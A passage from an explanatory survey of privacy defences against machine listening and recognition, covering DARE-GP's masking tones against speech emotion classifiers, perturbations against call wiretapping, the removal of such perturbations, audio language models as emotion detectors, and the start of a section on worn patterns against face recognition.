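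deception = (0.6 + 0.2)/2 + 50 = 50.4

If both transcripts stay correct and Vosk's confidence falls by 0.04 on average, the fitness is 50.4 × 0.96 = 48.4. If either transcript is wrong, the fitness is zero, however well the sound hides the emotion. Without this rule, a sound could get a high fitness by drowning out the speech.

The bonus gives the number of misreadings more weight than anything else in the deception score. The average fall can never exceed 1, so one extra misreading always outweighs it. The fall matters mainly at the start of the search, when few sounds fool the surrogate at all, and later to rank sounds that fool it equally often.

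As a result, the search gains almost nothing by pushing a recording well past the point where the surrogate's prediction changes. A larger margin would leave more room for differences between classifiers. The face tools in earlier sections mostly reward distance instead, which may work better against unknown recognisers. Testa and colleagues chose the value of 50 by trying several, but without access to the classifiers they used for testing.

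Multiplying the two parts also means that the search can accept lower confidence if it gets more misreadings. Ten misreadings with a 10% loss of confidence score about the same as nine with no loss. Only the minimum confidence and the ban on wrong transcripts prevent the search from doing this repeatedly.

### Results on seven unseen classifiers

Testa and colleagues used 10% of the TESS recordings to adapt the sound, 80% to test it, and the remaining 10% to train any emotion classifier that did badly on TESS. The test recordings contained phrases that the search had not used, but every TESS phrase is "Say the word" followed by a different word, and the speakers were the same two actresses. The test therefore covers new words from familiar voices, which is what a household needs, but the phrases vary far less than real commands do.

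Evasion success rate is the share of recordings in which the classifier misidentified the emotion but the speech-to-text program still transcribed the words correctly. Testa and colleagues counted only recordings whose emotion the classifier had identified correctly without the sound. The table compares DARE-GP with vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN), which shifts the frequencies of a voice as if the speaker's throat and mouth had changed size. All figures except the number of labels are percentages.

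| Classifier | Labels | Accuracy without protection | VTLN, evasion success | DARE-GP, evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 4 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 85.4 |
| Speech Emotion Analyzer | 10 | 92.1 | 23.0 | 67.5 |
| Speech Emotion Classification | 8 | 91.6 | 33.8 | 68.8 |
| CNN-MAA | 8 | 95.2 | 30.2 | 66.8 |
| Time-delay network | 8 | 67.8 | 25.1 | 69.0 |
| ResNet | 8 | 77.3 | 32.7 | 68.3 |
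| wav2vec | 4 | 96.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 |

Five classifiers with different designs gave nearly the same result, between 67% and 69%, which is good evidence that the tones do more than exploit the surrogate's quirks. Data Flair was easier to fool, but it was also the least accurate classifier to begin with.

In the remaining third of recordings, either the classifier still got the emotion right or the sound spoiled the transcript. The emotion was therefore still readable in at most a third of recordings, but the success rate doesn't give the exact share. A spoiled transcript can also reduce privacy, because the user has to repeat the command and the operator gets a second recording.

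An operator may be able to infer a person's mood from many commands even if the classifier gets most of them wrong. Suppose a classifier with eight labels still recognises anger in 30% of an angry person's commands and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven labels. Over 20 commands, it would label about six as angry and about two with each of the other labels, so the totals would usually reveal the person's mood. This assumes that the mood stays the same and the errors are independent, so real results would differ.

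Testa and colleagues tested whether an operator could infer the true emotion from a classifier's wrong answers. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the answers give no information about the true emotion and 1 when each answer corresponds to exactly one emotion. The values ranged from 0.09 to 0.36, and they concluded that an operator could not infer the emotion this way. The highest value was for wav2vec, which was also the classifier that the sound fooled least. Three other classifiers spread their errors fairly evenly, which protects a single command but makes it easier to infer the speaker's mood by combining results from many commands.

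### Why the gradient methods scored zero

The comparison included four other ways to alter speech. Two changed the overall shape of the frequency spectrum, like VTLN, and none of their success rates exceeded 8.2%. These methods distort the whole voice, so they also damage the words, while DARE-GP adds energy at only three frequencies.

The other two, the gradient methods FGSM and PGD, scored zero against all seven classifiers. They had changed the classifier's answer for more than 90% of the recordings, but only by altering the condensed features the classifier takes as input. Those features leave out much of the original signal, so turning them back into sound produced speech too garbled to transcribe.

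The zeros come from this conversion rather than from a general weakness of gradients. If a program computes the gradient for the sound wave itself, nothing needs converting back. *The Vocal Adversary* (Van Bemmel, 2022) did this to hide a speaker's gender, using WavLM, a network that takes the sound wave as input. When the user has access to the operator's network, the noise can be quiet enough for speech recognition to keep working.

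Like VTLN and the other voice changes, such noise needs a finished recording. Testa and colleagues acknowledged that none of the methods they compared with DARE-GP can work on live speech, and that these methods are not true competitors. The comparison therefore shows that DARE-GP keeps speech clearer than several convenient alternatives, but not how DARE-GP compares with the best universal noise that gradients could produce.

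### Resampling, rebuilding and filtering the sound

An operator who knows about DARE-GP can process each recording before classifying it. Testa and colleagues tried three processing methods, and the table shows the evasion success rate, in per cent, after each.

| Classifier | No countermeasure | Resampling | Spectrogram inversion | Band filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
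| Speech Emotion Analyzer | 67.5 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Speech Emotion Classification | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| CNN-MAA | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Time-delay network | 69.0 | 59.7 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| ResNet | 65.6 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| wav2vec | 35.8 | 44.2 | 35.8 | 27.6 |

Resampling changes how many numbers per second represent the sound. It can destroy a perturbation made of fine detail, as resizing can in photos, but a tone that lasts for seconds survives. Spectrogram inversion condenses the recording into a spectrogram and rebuilds the sound from it. Steady tones survive that too, because a spectrogram records this kind of energy. On wav2vec, resampling made the protection look stronger, presumably because it damaged the speech the classifier needed.

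For the band filter, Testa and colleagues assumed that the operator had worked out the three frequencies. The filter removed everything within 10 Hz of each, yet evasion success fell by at most 8.2 points. They explained that the filter also removed parts of the voice that the classifiers needed. That explanation is a little surprising, since the three 20 Hz bands cover only 60 Hz of a range almost 4,000 Hz wide. The paper doesn't report testing the filter on unprotected speech, which would have shown how much damage it does on its own.

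An operator could also subtract the tones instead of cutting out whole bands. In a frequency analysis of the full recording, a steady tone that lasts 2.5 seconds appears as a peak about 0.4 Hz wide. The operator could estimate the tone's strength and timing and subtract a matching wave, leaving the voice at that frequency in place. Echoes in a room would change each tone's strength and timing but not its frequency.

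The household plays the same three tones with every command, so the operator would soon have many recordings from which to estimate them. A reusable face mask has the same weakness, and three tones are much simpler to describe than a mask. Testa and colleagues did not test subtracting the tones from the recordings, and their three countermeasures are too limited to show that the sound resists an informed operator.

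The starting figures in this table also differ from those in the previous one for five of the seven classifiers, although Testa and colleagues say they used the same sound and recordings. Data Flair starts at 83.9% instead of 85.4%, and wav2vec at 35.8% instead of 30.4%. The differences do not change the order of the results much, but the wav2vec difference is larger than most of the countermeasures' effects, so a change of a few points in this table is weak evidence that a countermeasure works.

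### Could the operator train on protected speech?

Testa and colleagues did not test DARE-GP against an operator who trains a classifier on speech mixed with masking sounds. They argued that such an operator would need either the user's clean speech or the true emotion in each protected recording, and would have neither.

The first part of the assumption is doubtful for anyone who owned a smart speaker before buying a DARE-GP device, because the operator may still have their old commands. Testa and colleagues downloaded their own test recordings from the voice history Amazon keeps for its customers. The operator could label old commands with its own classifier, and several of the classifiers tested were more than 90% accurate on unprotected speech.

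More importantly, the operator does not need the user's speech to train a classifier. RAVDESS and TESS are public and come with emotion labels. The operator could add random three-tone sounds within the published limits to these recordings, or add the tones it had found in the household's recordings, and train on the result. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated Fawkes and LowKey in a similar way. The tones may be easier to learn than those perturbations because they have only twelve adjustable numbers.

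Researchers who hide speakers' identities already assume a better-equipped attacker. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) gives the attacker several recordings of each speaker and a copy of the protection system. Although the challenge asks developers to hide identity while preserving emotion, it would be useful to test DARE-GP against the same kind of attacker.

*Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) compared three ways to protect an emotion classifier from perturbed speech: training on perturbed recordings, training on recordings with random noise, and cleaning each recording with a generative network before classification. Cleaning consistently worked best. The perturbations tested were not steady tones like DARE-GP's, so the ranking may not hold for DARE-GP, but an operator could try all three against it.

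The user needs labelled speech to set up the protection. A tenth of the TESS recordings is up to 180 short clips, or 90 for each actress, across five emotions. A household following the same procedure would have to act out anger, fear and sadness dozens of times. Testa and colleagues suggested that a program could label ordinary recordings automatically. If that works for the user, it would also work for an operator with old recordings, which further weakens the assumption that the operator has no labels.

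### What the wav2vec result suggests

The sound performed by far the worst against the wav2vec classifier, failing in about two thirds of recordings even though the search had adapted it to the same speakers. Testa and colleagues nevertheless described this result as particularly significant because wav2vec differs so much from the surrogate.

A wav2vec network learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech before it is trained to recognise emotions. The other classifiers in the test mostly learned from small collections of acted speech. Pre-training may have taught wav2vec to ignore background sounds, or to use features of the voice that the tones do not affect. Neither its high accuracy nor its small number of labels explains the result well. CNN-MAA was almost as accurate and Data Flair also had four labels, but the sound fooled both much more often. The cause is still uncertain because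 the test included only one pre-trained network.

The result matters because pre-trained networks are now the norm. The standard emotion classifier in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, for example, is built on wav2vec 2.0, according to *StreamVoiceAnon+* (2026). Testing DARE-GP only on small networks trained from scratch would now overstate its protection, and its average over the seven classifiers in the original test is too optimistic for the same reason.

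Steady tones also leave some signs of emotion unchanged, such as how fast a person speaks, where they pause and how their pitch moves. Van Bemmel found a similar weakness in noise meant to hide a speaker's gender. Gradient noise made the WavLM classifier much less accurate but had no effect on a simple classifier that used only the average pitch of the voice. A perturbation that transfers between neural networks can therefore still fail against a method that measures other features of the voice.

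### Audio language models

An operator can ask an audio language model how the speaker in a recording feels, much as they can ask a multimodal model about a photo. Audio language models vary greatly in how well they use the sound of a voice.

In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 collections of emotional speech. Without further training, both did worse than conventional classifiers on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible. Small changes in the wording of the question also changed scores a lot, by as much as 49 points out of 100 for Qwen2-Audio on TESS, the collection Testa and colleagues used.

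Training less than 0.15% of Qwen2-Audio's parameters raised its score by an average of 23.7 points. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, its score rose from 66 to 91, compared with 77 for a conventional classifier. The trained model averaged 66 on acted speech but 40 on natural recordings from sources such as podcasts and television. Tests on acted speech, including DARE-GP's, therefore probably exaggerate how well an operator could recognise real emotions.

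*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) measured how much models learn from a voice beyond the words. It tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 kinds of question about emotion, the speaker and the surroundings. Across all 30 kinds, Gemini answered 75.3% correctly and the open models averaged 46.7%. When a synthetic voice read the same words in place of the original recording, Gemini's accuracy fell by 27.7 points and the open models' by 9.8, so Gemini was using much more of the information that a transcript leaves out.

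The open models scored lower despite having the relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models, Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and found signs of emotion and other properties of the voice that the models did not use reliably in their answers. Additional training on about 104,000 examples raised accuracy on one emotion test from 11.8% to 38.9% for Gemma and from 47.8% to 57.0% for Qwen. But on seven tests of emotion and sarcasm in conversation, with question formats that the training had not covered, Gemma became slightly worse and Qwen slightly better.

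Other recent tests found much weaker abilities. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) used models as judges in choices that depended on the emotion in a voice. In one test of 1,000 pairs, OpenAI's older GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model scored 34.0% from sound alone on LISTEN, another emotion test. Giving models measurements of the voice along with the recording improved accuracy in most settings. An operator could likewise give a model measurements that three tones hardly change, such as the length of pauses.

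None of these studies used DARE-GP's sound, so its effect on audio language models is unknown. Both models in *VoxEmo* process sound with part of Whisper, a pre-trained speech recogniser. A network that can recognise words in noisy audio may also be robust to three added tones, but the tones might still stop it from detecting emotion. The wav2vec result suggests that protection would be weaker than the figures for the small classifiers indicate. An operator who trains such a model on emotion could also include masked recordings in the training data.

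The words also become more important. In *VoxEmo*, prompting Qwen2-Audio to transcribe a recording before naming the emotion improved its score on six of the seven collections of natural speech. It usually lowered the score on acted speech, where actors say the same sentences in every mood. DARE-GP deliberately keeps the words clear, so an assistant that holds real conversations could detect a user's mood from them even if the tones hid all emotion in the voice.

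### Editing the voice instead

A user could change the voice itself in an existing recording. Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, using a phone app that alters pitch and tempo. They reasoned that people already know how to use such apps, whereas most protection tools require technical skill. They gave edited clips of actors to GPT-4o and to a small neural network that had been 97% accurate on emotional speech.

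Both attackers still gave many correct answers, although the researchers concluded that they consistently failed. For one TESS actress, the small network recognised the emotion in 10 of 36 edited clips and GPT-4o in 9. Both scores are about a quarter, more than the one in seven expected from guessing among seven emotions. The paper gives no accuracy for GPT-4o on unedited clips, so its errors may be due as much to its weakness at this task as to the editing.

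Pitch and tempo changes affect features that DARE-GP's tones do not, but an operator who can guess the settings can easily reverse them. A program could try a range of pitches and speeds and keep the version that sounds most like normal speech. Soumik and colleagues left reversal to future work, along with tests on wav2vec 2.0 and other pre-trained networks. They also did not measure whether speech recognition still worked on the edited clips, the requirement that made DARE-GP's task difficult.

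Van Bemmel proposed that people alter their own voices as they speak, which needs no software and works on live commands. In a small trial, speakers recorded the same words in various unusual voices to hide their gender. This might also hide emotion, but people would have to control their voices just when they are angry or upset.

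## Masking sounds on real devices and in live calls

To protect someone at home, DARE-GP has to play its masking sound aloud, and the smart speaker records it along with the voice and the room's echoes. Testa and colleagues tested this on two Amazon devices. The sound hid the emotion and left the words intact in about 81% of recordings when the simulated user was 1 foot away, and in about 71% at 9 feet. People on a call can avoid the room's effects by adding a masking sound electronically before their computer receives the audio. In both cases the operator can keep the recording and try to clean it, and experiments on voice identity suggest that cleaning often works.

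### What a room does to a computed sound

Sound travels from a loudspeaker to a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture. Engineers describe the result with a room impulse response r, which is what the microphone would pick up after a single click. A digital sound x is a long row of such clicks of different strengths, so the microphone receives many delayed copies of it added together:

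y(t) = Σ_k r(k) · x(t − k) + background noise

This scrambles a perturbation that depends on the exact values of neighbouring samples. A steady tone survives better because delayed copies of a sine wave add up to another sine wave of the same frequency, though its strength can still change a lot. If a reflected path is half a wavelength longer than the direct one, the reflection partly cancels the direct sound. Half a wavelength at 1,000 Hz is about 17 centimetres, so moving the microphone by a hand's breadth can make one of DARE-GP's tones much weaker while hardly affecting another.

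Sound weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles in the open, and by less in a room with echoes. A perturbation computed for one moment in a sentence can fail if it starts late.

Researchers usually simulate rooms while they compute the perturbation. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a simulator that calculates the room's response, r, from the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. The program applies many of these responses and searches for a perturbation that works across all of them. A perturbation that works in simulated rooms may not work in a real one. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports tests in an office at 50 centimetres, 2 metres and 3 metres. The effect on speech-to-text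 software fell quickly with distance, and overall success was minimal.

Masking sounds may work better when they are prepared using measurements of real rooms rather than simulated ones. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, used 615 impulse responses recorded in real places to prepare AudioShield, a system that stops software from transcribing speech. It protected an average of 82% of clips sent as digital files to four commercial transcription services, and 69% of clips played through the air to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. The assistants may use different recognisers from the four services, so playing the clips in a room may not explain the whole difference.

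Smart speakers also have several microphones and combine their signals, a technique called beamforming. If two microphones are 5 centimetres apart, sound from one side reaches the nearer one up to 0.15 milliseconds earlier. By delaying one signal to match the other before adding them, the device strengthens sound from a chosen direction and weakens the rest. Beamforming should therefore suppress noise from a masking loudspeaker across the room from the user.

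### Sending the sound through the casing

Testa and colleagues rested the masking loudspeaker against the smart speaker. The tones then reach the microphones partly through vibrations in its casing, so the room affects them less and they do not come from a single direction. This contact also lets the loudspeaker play more quietly.

The last stage of preparation takes place in the user's own room. The device plays several of the best sounds from the search, each at several volumes, while a microphone records them. A program mixes these recordings with the household's recorded speech and keeps the combination of sound and volume that scores highest. Outside programs cannot collect these recordings through Alexa, so the researchers used a separate microphone that touched the smart speaker.

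Testa and colleagues did not repeat the tests with a gap between the two devices, so nobody knows how much the contact contributes. A manufacturer could also cushion the microphones against vibration. The team did not test this countermeasure, but noted that no commercial smart speaker advertised it.

### Success by distance

In the main test, one loudspeaker stood in for the user and played the two actresses' recordings from TESS. The masking loudspeaker stayed against an Amazon Echo or the smaller Echo Dot and played at constant volume. The table gives the evasion success rate and the word error rate (the share of words that Alexa transcribed wrongly), both in per cent.

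| Distance | Echo, evasion success | Echo, word errors | Echo Dot, evasion success | Echo Dot, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 81.5 | 1.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 feet | 82.0 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 feet | 75.6 | 1.1 | 76.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 feet | 74.3 | 1.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 feet | not tested | not tested | 71.0 | 1.3 |

The text of the paper puts success at 1 foot at around 0.9, but its table gives about 0.81.

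Alexa understood the commands almost perfectly at every distance. Each TESS phrase has four words, so a word error rate of 1.3% could spoil at most about 5% of the transcripts. That is too few to explain the ten-point fall in success on the Echo Dot between 1 foot and 9 feet, so the classifier must have recognised the true emotion more often from further away. This is odd, because a distant voice arrives weaker while the tones stay equally loud. The Echo Dot may process a distant voice differently, but the researchers did not investigate this.

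These rates are higher than the 67% to 69% that DARE-GP reached against most classifiers when the researchers mixed the sound and speech digitally. Part of the gain is because Alexa transcribes noisy speech better than the free program used in the digital tests. The researchers also set aside a quarter of the TESS recordings to adapt the sound, up from a tenth.

Testa and colleagues gave no error rate for speech played across the room without the tones, so the loudspeaker and the room may have caused some of the 81%. They also did not name the emotion classifier behind these figures, which matters because the sound had done much worse against wav2vec than against the other classifiers in the digital tests.

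### Success by direction

In a separate test on the Echo Dot, the researchers placed the simulated user in eight directions around the device and played the masking sound from the small loudspeaker they later used for their automatic version. At 5 feet, success averaged 85.4% and ranged from 83.6% to 87.6%. At 9 feet, it averaged 71.45% and ranged from 60.4% to 77.2%.

All 16 rates are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 recordings per position. With 250 recordings, chance would typically shift a rate by about three points, so the 60.4% probably reflects a real weakness in that direction. Testa and colleagues found that success fell when the user and the masking loudspeaker were closely aligned. They thought the tones then disrupted the speech and caused more transcription errors, but they published no word error rates for this test.

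These results do not match those of the distance test. With the same recorded speech and the Echo Dot at 5 feet, the distance test gave 73.8% and this test gave 85.4%. The gap of almost 12 points is larger than the whole effect of moving from 1 foot to 9 feet in the distance test. A household with a different setup could therefore get a noticeably different result from either test.

### The automatic version and its loudness

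For everyday use, the device has to start the sound by itself. Testa and colleagues built a version that does this from a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with an ordinary microphone and loudspeaker. It listened for "Alexa" with a ready-made program and started the sound an average of 0.15 seconds after detecting the word. At 1 foot from the Echo Dot, it succeeded in 73.8% of recordings, compared with 76% for the same sound in an earlier trial without the automatic trigger. The device drew less than 3.7 watts.

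The short delay did little harm because the tones do not have to line up with particular syllables. But the device cannot mask the wake word, and an annoyed "Alexa" may reveal as much as the command that follows. Each tone also lasts at most four seconds, so the end of a long request would be unprotected unless the device repeated the sound.

The loudest masking sound measured 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background noise. That is quieter than normal conversation, but people can hear it. The university's announcement, *Smart Speakers, Smarter Protection* (Maranga, 2023), quotes Testa as saying that "only the smart speaker hears this noise". The team's survey contradicts him, since only nine of the 19 students who tried the system called the sound completely inaudible. Eight called it noninvasive, one called it somewhat distracting, and one was neutral.

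All 19 students said they would be somewhat or very willing to use DARE-GP. They also tried a mock-up of the main alternative, which records a command, alters it and plays it back to the smart speaker. The table of answers shows that nine were unwilling to use it, but the text gives 36.8%, which would be seven. The students had only a brief demonstration, and the researchers told them beforehand that both systems were meant to protect emotional information. Their answers are weak evidence of whether a family would put up with three tones after every command for months.

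Maranga reports that the team was working on patents and talking to companies about selling the device. The team also hoped to make every command sound neutral rather than like the wrong emotion. If that worked, combining the classifier's outputs over many commands would no longer reveal someone's mood.

### What the device tests leave open

The researchers downloaded the recordings from Alexa's voice history and ran emotion classifiers on them. The results show that the tones got through the microphones and into the stored recordings, which had been in doubt. None of the tests used an emotion classifier built by Amazon, so they don't show how one, perhaps trained on millions of real commands, would handle these recordings.

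The voices were also actors' voices, replayed at a volume the researchers controlled. A real person who is angry may shout, and the tones have the least effect where the voice is strong. Real users walk about, talk over each other and leave the television on. Testa and colleagues ran some tests in two homes but left longer trials in everyday conditions to future work. They tested the operator's countermeasures only on digital mixtures, so nobody has tried even the simple ones on the Alexa recordings.

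### Hiding the topic of a call

A caller has an advantage over the owner of a smart speaker, because the caller can choose the microphone. In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) built a microphone around a Teensy, a small programmable circuit board. The board adds a universal perturbation to the digital signal before passing it to the computer, so spyware there never gets a clean copy. The person at the other end hears the speech with some noise.

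The imagined eavesdropper transcribes huge numbers of calls with speech-to-text software and passes the transcripts to a program that detects topics. A person then listens to any call that the program flags with high confidence as concerning a topic of interest. The perturbation is meant to spoil the transcripts, whereas DARE-GP preserves them. Both systems add one prepared sound to live speech.

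Mathov and colleagues computed a perturbation δ three seconds long, which the board plays over and over. With δ³ for three copies in a row, x for a nine-second clip of speech and M for the speech-to-text model, the program minimises

c · ‖δ‖ − Loss(M(x), M(x + δ³))

The first term keeps the sound quiet, and the second pushes the new transcript away from the original. The user can make the sound louder or softer during a call by multiplying δ by a constant, which worked about as well as computing a new perturbation for each volume. The method requires full access to the eavesdropper's speech-to-text model, here the open model Deep Speech. This access makes the user's task much easier, though Mathov and colleagues justified it by assuming a powerful eavesdropper.

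The researchers played 60 recorded debate speeches by ten people into the microphone and sent them through four calling apps. The table gives the percentage of each speech's ten leading topics that the eavesdropper still recovered, with random noise for comparison. In the last column, every value of the noise was at maximum strength.

| Where the eavesdropper listened | Computed perturbation | Random noise | Random noise, maximum strength |
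|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's computer, before Skype | 10.0 | 36.0 | 38.1 |
| Listener's computer, after Skype | 20.3 | 42.1 | 31.5 |
| After Zoom | 18.8 | 29.8 | 27.5 |
| After Slack | 18.1 | 34.0 | 32.6 |
| After Google Meet | 23.1 | 34.5 | 30.1 |

Sending the audio through Skype doubled the share of topics recovered, probably because Skype's compression discards parts of the perturbation. After Skype, Zoom and Slack, the random noise was quieter than the perturbation, so the results for those three services exaggerate the benefit of computing a perturbation instead of using random noise. Google Meet is a fairer test because the random noise was slightly louder there, and the perturbation still hid more.

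An eavesdropper needs only one correct topic to pick out a call, so Mathov and colleagues also counted the speeches in which the program found at least one true topic with high confidence. At a threshold of 0.95, this happened in about a fifth of speeches after every app. Results varied widely between speakers. At a threshold of 0.8, the program found no true topic in any speech by three of the ten speakers, but it found a true topic in seven of the eight speeches by another man.

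Longer speeches were generally harder to protect. The longest lasted under eight minutes, but many calls are longer. If each five-minute stretch independently had a one-in-five chance of revealing the topic, a half-hour call would reveal it about 74% of the time. Stretches of one conversation are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

AudioShield needs no access to the eavesdropper's model. It condenses speech x into a code with an encoder E, adds the same perturbation δ to every code and turns the result back into speech with a decoder D:

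x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The decoder produces natural-sounding speech, so this approach avoids the harsh noise of most universal perturbations. Jin and colleagues computed δ on an open model and protected 90.6% of clips against Google's transcription service, 77.8% against Amazon's and 85.4% against OpenAI's Whisper. An older universal noise, of the same general kind as the one on the Teensy, protected 31.1%, 32.3% and 24.4%. The Teensy's results against Deep Speech therefore probably overstate how well it would work against an unknown modern recogniser.

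AudioShield protected 87.5% of speech in real-time tests. The researchers counted a clip as protected once half of its characters were wrong. Mathov and colleagues had already objected to that measure because the correct half may be enough to identify the topic. In the researchers' comparison of models, the encoder and decoder took almost 0.9 seconds to process a clip, a delay that callers would notice.

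### Can an operator remove the sound?

Mathov and colleagues found an easy way to undo their own protection. When the caller pauses, the recording contains almost nothing but the perturbation. An eavesdropper can invert a short sample from the pause and add it to the rest of the call. This cancelled most of the perturbation's effect. They suggested playing the perturbation only while the caller speaks.

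Averaging could get around that, as it could for a reusable face mask. The pattern repeats every three seconds, so a five-minute call contains 100 copies. In the Skype test, the speech was about 6.8 times as strong as the perturbation. Averaging 100 copies would reduce the speech to about 0.7 times the perturbation's strength, and averaging an hour's worth would reduce it to 0.2 times. Gaps in playback would make the copies harder to line up, and compression would make the estimate of the pattern less accurate. Mathov and colleagues suggested using a different perturbation for each computer in a company, so that discovering one would not expose everyone.

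Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, made the most systematic test of removal, using perturbations that hide who is speaking. They compared operators at three levels of knowledge:

- An ignorant operator knows nothing about the perturbation and tries general treatments, such as compression or added noise.
- A semi-informed operator has the program that makes the perturbations, and trains a network on pairs of clean and perturbed speech.
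- A well-informed operator has a remover that its developers trained together with the program that makes the perturbations.

The measure of privacy is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a recogniser rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the rates, in per cent, for male speakers and a recogniser that was not used to compute the perturbations. MI-FGSM is the momentum method used on photos, and the one-pass network produces a perturbation without repeated steps.

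| Treatment of the recording | MI-FGSM | One-pass network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Protected, no treatment | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| Ignorant: ordinary noise-removal network | 18.1 | 11.7 |
| Ignorant: a little random noise added | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Semi-informed: network trained on pairs | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Well-informed: jointly trained remover | not applicable | 1.2 |

Adding random noise removed most of the protection, although it moved the sound wave further from the original. Chen and colleagues concluded that an ignorant operator cannot eliminate the perturbation, which is true of the sound wave, but privacy depends on whether the recogniser works again. Noise-removal software trained on everyday sounds had almost no effect, presumably because these perturbations do not resemble everyday noise.

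The semi-informed operator is the most realistic threat, as with Fawkes and LowKey. This operator restored recognition almost completely against the one-pass network. The well-informed case suits a user who wants a trusted party to be able to restore the original speech, and it would threaten privacy only if the remover leaked.

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, tested removal in a different setting. Anonymisation software replaces a speaker's voice with another. An attacker trying to identify the speaker collects ordinary recordings of possible speakers, perhaps from social media, runs them through the same software and looks for a match. The researchers perturbed these reference recordings so that the software turned them into largely unintelligible speech.

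This raised a strong attacker's equal error rate from 14% to 45% with one of the two anonymisers tested. The strongest version also raised one speech-to-text program's word error rate on the reference recordings from 1.9% to 29.6%. When the size of the perturbation was limited, the word error rate was 7.0% and the attacker's equal error rate was still 44.5%.

The attacker could remove this protection too. A diffusion model trained on clean speech lowered the equal error rate to 20–22%. Another, trained on perturbed speech, removed nearly all the protection whenever the perturbation's strength was limited. Panariello and colleagues argue that the perturbation still deters attackers because running such a model takes a lot of computing power. That may discourage someone searching through millions of voices, but it is unlikely to discourage someone interested in one person.

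### From identity to emotion

Neither removal study included an emotion classifier, and nobody has published a test of these removers on DARE-GP's tones. The finding about semi-informed operators probably applies to emotion masking too, because a network trained on pairs of clean and altered speech learns to restore the sound, whatever the alteration was meant to hide. Even ordinary noise-removal software might remove the tones, since they resemble the hum of an appliance.

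Adding random noise works against identity perturbations because it disrupts the fine detail they depend on, but it probably would not work against steady tones, which should survive it as they survived resampling. A network built to remove the tones might also find them but fail to recover the speech they covered. If a tone drowns out the voice at some frequency, the network has to estimate the missing sound, and its estimate may fit an average speaker better than an angry one.

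Hiding a speaker's identity does not hide their mood either. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the pitch of protected and original speech. The protected recordings were much harder to match to a speaker, but the rise and fall of the voice, an important sign of emotion, was almost unchanged.

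## Patterns worn in front of a camera

People filmed in a street or shop don't control the camera, so they can alter only their appearance. Researchers have tried face paint, glasses, stickers and printed clothing. In a 2026 trial with 20 people, face paint reduced recognisers' accuracy to 26% in simulation but only to 80% on real faces. Most of this clothing on sale is designed to fool software that detects people in a picture without identifying them.

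### Why the pattern has to be visible

The perturbations in digital photos change each pixel by perhaps 8 or 16 brightness steps out of 255. If someone printed such a faint pattern on a shirt, very little of it would reach the recogniser, because printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and the pattern's contrast shrinks in dimmer light. In shade, a difference of 8 steps may become 2 or 3, less than the camera's own noise.

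Distance removes fine detail. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills 100 pixels, each pixel covers 1.5 millimetres of skin. Farther away, where the face fills 30 pixels, each pixel covers 5 millimetres and records the average colour of that patch, so thin light and dark lines merge into one shade. Angle matters too, because a flat pattern turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide.

Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each point, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points. Its software then removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the picture. Faint detail can be lost because it looks much like noise. In digital photos, moving the sampling points by half a pixel undid most of MI-FGSM's protection on three recognisers, and when a person walks past a camera, the sampling points shift relative to the pattern in every frame. A worn pattern therefore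 needs broad shapes and strong contrast, which make it visible to people.

### Preparing a pattern for changing conditions

To make a pattern survive some of this variation, researchers use a method called expectation over transformations. It is the visual counterpart of the simulated rooms that researchers use for masking sounds. At each step the program draws random conditions t, such as the pattern's size, rotation and lighting. It renders the pattern P on a photo x under those conditions and measures the effect. For a face recogniser f, it looks for the pattern that minimises

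average over t of cos(f(t(x, P)), f(x))

A pattern that works from only one angle scores poorly on this average. The program therefore produces a pattern that is less effective at the best angle but has some effect at the others. The list of conditions limits how well the pattern works, and for clothing that list must also include folds.

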